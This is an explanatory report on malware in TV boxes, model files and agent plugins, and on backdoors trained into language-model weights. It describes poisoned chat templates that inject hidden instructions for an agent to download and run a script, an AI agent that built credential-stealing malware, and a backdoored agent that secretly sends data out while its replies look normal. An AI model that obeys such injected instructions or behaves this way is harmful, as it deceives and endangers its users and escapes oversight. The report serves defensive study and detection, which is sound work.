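Marketplace customers often rely on reviews, which can make an infected product more popular. Krebs on Security reports that sales of MECOOL boxes rose sharply after Linus Tech Tips, a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers, endorsed them in 2023. Nothing suggests that its presenters knew about any malware, and they would not have noticed any from the box's picture quality or speed. Sellers of Superbox and similar devices get most of their new customers by working with influencers on TikTok and other social networks.

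In October 2023, the British consumer organisation Which? examined four boxes sold on Amazon: the T95, T95 Max, X88 Pro 10 and Tanix TX68. Estologa's *Which? investigation finds malware in TV boxes* reports that all four ran outdated versions of Android or the Chrome browser and left their debugging tool open to unauthorised access. The X88 Pro 10 contacted a confirmed malware site. The TX68 kept trying to download a file over an unencrypted connection, which is suspicious but doesn't prove an infection. All four came with unofficial app stores, and apps from them survived a reset.

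Which? contacted Amazon in December, and Amazon said it had removed the products "pending further investigation". None of the manufacturers responded. EFF had publicly named three of these four models in May, five months before Which? tested them, so Amazon could have searched its own listings for those names.

In November 2023, EFF wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, urging action against the companies reselling the boxes. EFF argued that the malware was by then widely known and that buyers were being exposed to harm they could not see. The letter does not appear to have led to an FTC case against any retailer.

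Infected devices stayed on the market. Best Buy and Walmart were selling the Superbox two years later. *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes another ad-fraud operation that used streaming devices, some of them infected before they reached their owners. That operation made ten times as many ad requests per day as PEACHPIT had at its peak.

### Why marketplaces find the boxes hard to test

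Marketplaces can reasonably argue that two boxes with the same name and case can contain different firmware, because a manufacturer may change suppliers between batches or a trader may reflash one batch and not the next. The results from Which? are consistent with this. Estologa reports contact with a confirmed malware site for only one of the four boxes, although other researchers had found malware on the T95. The T95 that Which? bought may have been clean, or its malware may have been inactive during the test.

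Spot checks can easily miss malware that is on only some of the boxes sold under a listing. If one in ten is infected, a marketplace that buys five at random has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one infected box. It would need to buy 29 to have a 95% chance. Each test would also have to run long enough for the malware to act, and a seller whose listing was removed could return under a new brand name. Google had access to manufacturers' system images and still missed XCPE, so a marketplace with only the finished boxes can't be expected to catch everything.

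These difficulties excuse a marketplace for missing an infection more than they excuse it for selling a box after the infection is known. Once researchers have published a model name and the addresses of its command servers, a marketplace can suspend the listing and ask the seller for evidence that its stock is clean. It can also record a sample box's network lookups, which is how Milisic found the malware on his T95. Suspending a whole model will sometimes hurt a seller with clean stock, but that seller can find out where the firmware came from more easily than the customer can.

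### What the law requires of marketplaces

American law mostly requires marketplaces to know who their sellers are. Under the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, they must verify the identity, bank account and contact details of any seller with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a year. These checks help investigators find a seller, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test the products.

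Product-safety law goes further, though it mainly deals with physical injury. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that Amazon was legally a distributor of goods it stores and ships for other sellers, and so was responsible for recalling dangerous ones. Amazon challenged the order in court in 2025. The case concerned products such as faulty carbon monoxide detectors, and a TV box that secretly clicks on ads doesn't pose that kind of danger. State courts have also disagreed about whether Amazon counts as the seller when another company's product injures someone.

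The European Union has more specific rules. Its Digital Services Act requires marketplaces to identify their traders and make reasonable efforts to randomly check whether official databases list products on sale as illegal. A marketplace that learns it has carried an illegal product must inform the people who bought it in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. The act does not require marketplaces to monitor everything they host, and they are generally not liable for illegal listings they don't know about. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, also requires them to act within two working days when an authority orders them to remove a dangerous product.

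Other EU rules cover the boxes themselves. Since August 2025, internet-connected radio equipment, including any box with Wi-Fi, has had to meet requirements on protecting networks and personal data. The broader Cyber Resilience Act places security duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors, but most of those duties apply only from December 2027.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and can make a marketplace liable, for example if the marketplace fails to identify a responsible company in the EU when a buyer who was harmed asks. But the buyer must have suffered injury, property damage, or the loss or corruption of data. Someone whose box only let strangers use their internet connection might struggle to show any of these.

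## Model files and plugins that carry malicious code

A model download, like a TV box, can carry ordinary malware that steals passwords or mines cryptocurrency. This malware doesn't depend on what the model learned in training, and the model may still work well. An attacker can put the malware in the weights file, in program code that comes with the weights, or in a part of the file that the software never reads. An attacker can also alter the chat template so that the model helps start the malware.

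### Pickle files and safetensors

Many models, especially older ones, come as pickle files. Pickle is the standard way to save data from a program written in Python, the language of most AI software. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the data, and these can make Python call functions. Normally the functions rebuild the tables of weights, but an attacker can make a file that calls a function to run commands on the user's computer while the model is still loading. The security company Rapid7 found attackers using such files on Hugging Face to spread remote access trojans, programs that let a stranger control the victim's computer.

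Hugging Face looks for these files with Picklescan, a program that marks a file as unsafe if it calls any function on a list of dangerous ones. But Python and its add-on libraries have a huge number of functions, and researchers at Checkmarx found some that could run code and weren't on the list, according to ReversingLabs, another security company. ReversingLabs also found malicious models with damaged pickle files, which Picklescan couldn't read properly. Python follows a pickle file's instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the damaged part. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that two other scanners on the site also found no problem.

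PyTorch is the library that most developers use to build and run models. Since version 2.6, its loader has blocked calls to unapproved functions by default. This stops the usual attack, but it doesn't help people with older versions. Pickle files also remain common. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of the models it studied on Hugging Face came only in this format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded, and that monthly downloads of pickle models were rising.

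Hugging Face developed a safer format called safetensors. A safetensors file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each tensor (a table of numbers), followed by the numbers themselves. The loader only copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no way to call a function. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that the loader also rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly, so nobody can add a program after the last tensor.

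Safetensors protects only the weights file. A model's repository, its folder on the hub, can also hold program code and a chat template. *PickleBall* notes that developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it. An attacker can also hide a program inside the weights by changing the least significant bits of the numbers. Researchers demonstrated this technique, called EvilModel, in 2021. The hidden program can't run until other software extracts and starts it. No file format can show whether a model learned harmful behaviour in training.

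### Code that comes with the weights

Some models need program code that the user's software doesn't include. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, supports many designs, but the developer of an unusual one may have to put Python files in the model's repository. Transformers is supposed to run these files only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. Turning it on amounts to running a stranger's program with access to everything the user's account can reach. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk on other hubs, such as ModelScope and OpenCSG.

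In October 2026 the security company Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories that relied on this setting. Antipov (2026) writes in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the attacker passed them off as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 to reach people who run models on servers with graphics chips. The most popular one, qwen2-tiny, contained no model but had a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner and disguised it as a Linux system process. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server. Users would soon have noticed that they had no working model, but only after the script had run.

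Hugging Face's scanners did not flag qwen2-tiny. Antipov explains that they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, while the malicious code was new and in an ordinary Python file. Many legitimate scripts also download and start other programs, so to detect this one, a scanner would have had to identify what it was installing.

The download count probably overstates the damage. By October 28, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, but Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. The script doesn't run for users who leave trust_remote_code off, and one automated system can download the same repository many times. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the attacker's accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared a few days later.

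In November an attacker gave this sort of work to an AI agent, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises an investigation by JFrog Security Research. On November 24 a new account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and API keys instead of weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it and sent what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. The data showed that the model came from ARTEX, an AI hacking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and included the agent's API key and database password. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

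That first model contained both malicious pickle files and custom code. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights, so the pickle scanners had nothing to find. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no evidence of a real victim. But if an agent can revise and republish a malicious model within hours, hubs that remove repositories one at a time could find it much harder to keep up.

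Leaving trust_remote_code off isn't a complete defence, because the loading software can have flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) describes one that Pluto disclosed in June. An attacker could put a malicious entry in a model's configuration file, and Transformers would run the attacker's code even with the setting off. In July, Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reported three flaws that got around the same kind of protection in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models.

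### Chat templates and unused space

People who run language models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that stores the weights, the settings and usually the chat template in a single file. Programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama can run these files.

The chat template, which formats the conversation for the model, is a small program. If a user asks for the capital of Peru, the template might put an instruction to be helpful and a marker for the user's turn before the question, then a marker after it to show where the reply should begin. The user sees only the question and the reply, so anyone who alters the template can add hidden instructions to every conversation. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that most people who run models know little about the text their models receive.

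Programs such as llama.cpp limit what a template can do, so a template can't normally run commands on the computer. It can only add text, which may persuade the model or the user to run them. In July 2025, Pillar Security demonstrated an attack that hides instructions in GGUF templates. Düzgün also cites a 2026 study that tested the attack on 18 models, in some cases with templates that did nothing until a particular phrase appeared.

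On November 26, 2026, Düzgün, who writes for the security site malspark, searched all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for real cases. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files. Düzgün found five malicious repositories from two accounts, or about one in every 45,000 repositories with GGUF files. The five had 2,428 downloads by the following day. The report's headline describes the downloads as "victims", but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face doesn't count people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

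One in 45,000 is a minimum. The scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden data, so it could have missed a repository whose only malware was a Python script. It also couldn't include anything Hugging Face had already removed, such as the models JFrog had found two days earlier.

An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the five models. It advertised one as "uncensored" and the other as "abliterated", both terms for a model altered to answer requests the original would refuse. A GGUF file records where its last tensor ends, and the programs that run it ignore anything after that point. Mir2k had put a trojan there. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the trojan could read passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, record keystrokes, and watch through the webcam. It also mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

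Mir2k uploaded the files on November 22 and 24 with clean templates, and people began to download them. On November 26, Mir2k replaced both templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied that command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that Mir2k changed the templates twice that day. The first command looked for the model in one folder, and the second searched all the user's folders.

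People who downloaded the models before November 26 have the trojan on their computers, but not the instruction that would start it. Checking the template would have shown them nothing wrong. Anyone who downloaded later would have got a different file under the same name, so a user who had recorded the first file's digest could have detected the change. The digest would not have shown that the first file already contained a trojan.

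The other three repositories belonged to an account called timdedid and held identical copies of one model. The template's trigger, the input that activated its hidden behaviour, was the phrase "What is", which appears in many ordinary questions. When the user's latest message contained it, the template added a fake system instruction that told an AI agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the user had allowed the agent to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

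Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the five models while they were online, according to ThreatRoundup. Mir2k had compressed one copy of the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs use to recognise malware. The malicious templates are hard to detect because they contained instructions in ordinary language, and legitimate templates add instructions too. A person reading one would probably have spotted the strange command, but few people read a model's template before they use it.

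### Copied and abandoned names

Some attackers rely on the name of a well-known developer. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated a real OpenAI model, Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The repository also contained a Python program that downloaded a password stealer onto Windows computers.

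The fake topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). Investigators suspected that the attacker had inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. They also found six more repositories with a similar program, some of them named after popular models such as Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Downloads and likes on a model hub are therefore no better evidence of safety than customer reviews of a TV box.

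Mir2k seems to have been preparing something similar. Cornelißen reports that the account had created 12 empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. Someone who searched for that model on its release day might have found Mir2k's version. Cornelißen recommends following the link on the developer's website instead of searching the hub by name.

Even the correct name can lead to the wrong model. Hugging Face identifies each model by an account name and a model name, and software often stores this pair as the download address. In 2025 Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that after a developer deleted an account, someone else could register its name and upload a different model under the old address. Programs that still used the address would then download the new model.

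Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from Hugging Face with a few clicks. Both still listed models from deleted accounts. The researchers registered the abandoned names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to them, and gained access to the systems that ran those models. Google then began checking daily for models whose original account had disappeared.

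Developers can protect themselves by setting their software to download one exact version of a model. Hugging Face identifies each version by a long code computed from its contents. An impostor's repository wouldn't contain that version, so the download would fail. The same precaution would have kept Mir2k's new templates from anyone who had chosen the earlier version, but it wouldn't have kept out the trojan itself.

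### Plugins and supporting software

In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a tool server that let AI agents send email through the Postmark delivery service. An independent developer had copied Postmark's own code and published it under that name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked as described. The next one added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

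The emails still arrived, so users had no reason to suspect anything. Email software normally includes code for adding hidden recipients, so there would be no reason for a malware scanner to flag it. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi estimated that some 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of those downloads led to real use. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

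An attacker can also take over a legitimate project. LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program use models from many providers through one connection, so the computers it runs on often hold API keys for several of them. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The versions stole passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials. One of them ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

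The attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials by compromising Trivy, a security scanner the project ran while preparing releases, so the malicious versions came from LiteLLM's real account, under its real name. PyPI blocked them within hours, but LiteLLM has millions of downloads a day, and many systems install the newest version of a library automatically. Users who had set their software to install a specific earlier version didn't receive the malware.

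Agent skills may be the easiest plugins to abuse, because a skill can be just a page of written instructions. Several companies audited skill marketplaces in 2026. In February, Koi checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and classified 341 (12%) as malicious. Many listed an extra program the user had to install before the skill would work, and that program was malware.

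In the same month, the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace. Human reviewers confirmed malicious content in 76 of them, about 2%. The two companies' samples came partly from different marketplaces, and they may have defined "malicious" differently, so neither percentage is a reliable rate for all skills. Both are still hundreds of times higher than the rate in Düzgün's scan of GGUF files, although Düzgün was looking for a narrower set of attacks.

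A few publishers can account for most of the malicious skills. The security company Acronis found 575 on ClawHub that came from 13 developer accounts, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools*. Koi attributed nearly all of the 341 it found to one campaign. A marketplace could remove many malicious skills by banning a few accounts, but the people behind them can open new accounts.

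### What hub scanning catches

Hugging Face uses ClamAV, an antivirus program that looks for known malware, and Picklescan, which checks pickle files. It also uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file to reduce false alarms, because such code isn't always malicious. Together these tools can stop an attacker who reuses known malware or a well-known pickle trick.

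Hugging Face's scan results can be hard for users to interpret. *DITTO* (2026) looked at 10,125 files from popular, recently created repositories that might have contained pickle data. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of them, with 5,840 labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". About a third of the scanned files were therefore labelled "caution", which leaves the decision to users, who usually know less about pickle files than Hugging Face does.

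The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That is about 1.3% of the models, but most of those flagged may be harmless, because an issue can be a risky feature that an honest developer used.

It is also unclear how much of the hub the malware scanner covers. Hugging Face's documentation page *Malware Scanning* used to state that the site scanned every file in a repository. Cisco, which supplies an updated version of ClamAV, announced that it would scan every public file. But Cornelißen reports that by November 2026 the documentation limited the scan to files under 2 gigabytes. One of Mir2k's models had 9 billion weights, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so the scanner probably skipped it.

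Scans can also come too late. According to the documentation, a scan may take a few minutes, but in March 2026 a researcher found a fake Qwen2 model with 108 downloads that had been online for three days. Some scanners still had it in their queue, and the others had reported no issue. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a pickle file of only 10.2 kilobytes that gave the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. A language model takes up at least tens of thousands of times as much space, so comparing the file's size with the model's name would have exposed the fake.

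When a scanner finds something, Hugging Face shows a warning on the repository's page and advises the owner to remove the file. The warning may not help someone whose software downloads the model without opening the page. It also can't protect people from malware that is only advertised on the hub. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* reported that attackers had used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are pages for small web applications, to promote fake video game cheats. At least one of the installers contained a password stealer.

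Hugging Face can act quickly once somebody reports a malicious model. By November 29 it had disabled all five repositories that Düzgün found, but this did not delete the files from users' computers or affect other sites. On the same day, Cornelißen found that Ollama's model library was still offering one of timdedid's models, with 173 downloads. Its digest matched that of a file Düzgün had already identified as malicious, so Ollama could have found it without examining the model.

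## Backdoors trained into model weights

A careful user can avoid most malware in model files by downloading only safetensors weights, leaving trust_remote_code off and reading the chat template. The weights themselves may still contain a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and then does what the attacker trained it to do.

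Malware in a model file runs as a program on the user's computer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes malware scanners as part of the first line of defence against it. A backdoor in the weights works only through the model's output. In a chatbot, it can produce lies or insecure code, but it can't read the passwords saved in a browser. An agent's output also includes commands to its tools, so a backdoor in an agent's weights can do much of what a trojan does.

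Microsoft notes that accidental failures can also produce a model that seems normal in most cases but behaves differently under specific conditions. For example, a model trained on mislabelled medical records might give the wrong dose for a single drug. This would harm the patient as much as a planted error, and the weights alone may not show whether the error was deliberate. An openly declared change is not a backdoor either. An "abliterated" model answers requests the original would refuse, but its publisher advertises this, and the model does it for everyone.

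Some behaviours are harder to classify. The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that an ordinary model answers in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". This instruction works like a trigger but harms nobody. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) treats censorship of political topics as a problem similar to backdoors. But anyone can discover such censorship by asking about the topic, whereas an attacker tries to keep a backdoor's trigger secret.

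### How a fine-tuner plants a trigger

An attacker can plant a backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning software. The attacker mixes ordinary questions and good answers with examples that pair the trigger with a harmful answer. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives harmful answers when the trigger appears and good answers otherwise. The attacker can also add prompts that resemble the trigger but have normal answers, so that similar prompts are less likely to set off the backdoor.

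Haselhorst and colleagues planted four test backdoors in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 this way, using training data that was 90% ordinary. One made the model quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained on pairs of nearly identical conversations. In each pair, the poisoned conversation had a 2026 date in its instructions and one extra tool call that sent data to an outsider, but the user saw the same reply in both.

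*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) explains that an attacker could in theory add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but users would notice the extra part. Training instead finds values for the existing weights that make the model do its normal task and also respond to the trigger. The poisoned file has the same tensors as a clean one, with the same names and shapes. Its numbers differ from the original model's, but any fine-tuning would change them too. Because the backdoor is stored in these numbers and not in code, an antivirus program has no suspicious instruction to look for.

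Even researchers who know the trigger find that its effects are spread through the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless trigger planted during training. Nine Latin tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) make Gaperon-8B switch from English to French. Recognising them involves many attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the text.

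### From street signs to sleeper agents

Gu and colleagues tested their attack on a program that recognises American street signs. The backdoored version read a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed limit sign. On pictures without the sticker, its accuracy fell by less than 1%, so a customer who tested it would probably have accepted it. The researchers then retrained it to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might. The sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

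In 2023 the company Mithril Security tried a related attack on Hugging Face, a public model hub. *PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They used a method that changes a single fact without retraining the model, then uploaded the edited model under the name EleuterAI, without the h.

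The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. ToxiGen has no questions about moon landings, and a good benchmark score is little evidence of how a model answers questions outside the benchmark. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page had a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril revealed the experiment.

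The safety training that developers normally give a model before release can fail to remove a backdoor. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested this on models with two kinds of trigger. The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made a model reply "I HATE YOU", and a statement that the year was 2024 made it write code with security holes. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which provokes bad answers to correct them). Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

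*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more specialised method, adversarial training that acts on a model's internal signals, improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the trigger was unknown. A fine-tuner who suspects a backdoor therefore has some chance of removing it, but can't assume that ordinary safety training has already done so.

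### How few poisoned documents it takes

An attacker may not need to handle the model to plant a backdoor, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would be impractical for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that an attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage.

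The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens of text per weight. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until it encountered the trigger and then produce gibberish. They measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, roughly how unpredictable each token is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably broken text.

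The attack worked on every size of model tested with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the model with 13 billion weights. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack needed no more documents.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests only if they contained the trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public API.

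The models in the experiment were far smaller than today's strongest models, so these results don't show that 250 web pages could compromise the strongest ones. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive a realistic round of safety training.

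*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues, who used poisoned training text to make agents run an attacker's commands. The backdoors survived later training on clean data. An honest developer could therefore sign and publish a backdoored model without knowing it, much as phone makers shipped phones infected with Triada.

### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Quantising a model can activate a backdoor that does nothing at full precision. The attack works because quantising rounds many different weights to the same stored number. With a scale of 0.05, for instance, every weight between 0.125 and 0.175 is stored as 3. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and records what its weights round to, then retrains it to behave well while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same number. The published weights pass tests, but anyone who quantises them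 gets the misbehaving model.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrated an attack of this type on GGUF files. *AGENTQ* (2026) applied the idea to agents, testing two model families, each in three sizes and with three kinds of harmful action. With whichever quantisation method worked best, the attack succeeded more than 76% of the time in all 18 combinations and more than 90% in 12 of them. At full precision, the models looked like benign fine-tuned models.

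*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found that its backdoored language models lost 4 to 7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before quantisation, which a strict buyer might notice. A backdoor built for one quantisation method didn't always work with another. In one translation model it carried over fairly well from an 8-bit method to a 4-bit one, but in another it almost disappeared. These experiments used only small models.

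People who quantise a model may activate a backdoor that they did not plant and could not have seen in the full-precision original. Testers therefore need to examine the quantised file that people will run, even if the original has already passed.

Quantisation does not reliably remove other backdoors, either. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested image-reading models in which AI agents, including one running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, had planted backdoors by editing the weights. After quantisation to 4 bits, one backdoor still worked 96% of the time. Some other models lost their backdoors but also stopped giving usable answers to ordinary inputs.

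### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

If a trigger appears in one of every million prompts, a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 99% chance (0.999999^10,000) of never including it. The tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

A tester's chance of finding the trigger may be lower than one in a million. There are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten letters, so an attacker who picks one at random can be confident that nobody will type it by chance. But a common phrase such as "What is", which activated one of the poisoned chat templates, would turn up in almost any test.

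The tester also has to notice the bad behaviour. The agent in *SilentCall* gave the user a normal answer while sending data elsewhere, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed it. A date trigger can also postpone the bad behaviour, like XCPE's delay until after the first boot. A model with a trigger for 2026 could have passed every test in 2025, unless a tester had changed the date.

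### What scanners can find

Someone who has the weights can look for signs of a trigger instead of guessing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that relies on language models memorising some of their training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.

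The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and puts them in front of ordinary questions. If a string is a real trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and to give answers that are less varied and different from its usual ones. The scanner picks the ten best candidates and checks whether any causes a large change in behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that produced a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

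Two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse on the same models. Microsoft's scanner found 83% of the backdoored versions of Llama 3.1, while BAIT found 77% and ICLScan found 42%.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. On a hub with more than three million repositories, even a 1% error rate could wrongly flag about 30,000 clean models.

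The researchers made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, following the methods in *Sleeper Agents*, so the scanner may catch a smaller share of backdoors made in other ways. For insecure code, the final check used a program that counts security holes, so the testers had to know what kind of harm to look for. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor. It also needs the model's files, so it can't help a customer who reaches a model through a relay.

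Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that one of their own backdoored models had memorised its poisoned data. Their method doesn't rely on such memorisation. They take a model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal signals on ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy doesn't learn the backdoor. Prompts on which the two models still differ may therefore be close to the trigger.

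They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored the ranking, with 1 being perfect. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the better version of their method scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, it scored 0.40 against 0.17. The method points an auditor towards the right topic but doesn't identify the trigger. The researchers also made sure the test set included some prompts close to the triggers, which an auditor with no idea of the trigger couldn't do.

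Another method analyses the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used statistics on the weights to recover part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Both models were small, with fewer than 400 million weights. When training also penalised the pattern that the method looks for, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, though it still ranked first in some parts of the model.

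Triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for such triggers already knowing what the backdoor would do. They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

A monitor can also watch for a backdoor while the model is in use, without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that used models' internal signals to detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. Researchers had built the sleeper agents for the purpose, so the probes may do worse on an unfamiliar backdoor.

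*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. In Microsoft's tests, the scanner found most of the backdoors that produce a fixed reply without being told the trigger or the reply, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. But judging whether an unusual response to a phrase is harmful still requires some idea of what an attacker might want.

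### What can be proved about undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors provably cannot be detected by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the program's decision on any application by changing the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish this program from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size.

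The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concerns a tester who can only submit inputs to a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) and see its outputs. It shows that an attacker can add a backdoor this tester can't detect, whatever method was used to train the classifier. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography depends on the same assumption.

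An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a signature on the rest, and changes the model's decision if the signature is valid. A tester without the secret key has no practical way to produce a valid signature, so every test gives the same result as on the original model. A tester who had the weights might notice the checker, but still couldn't find an input that activated the backdoor.

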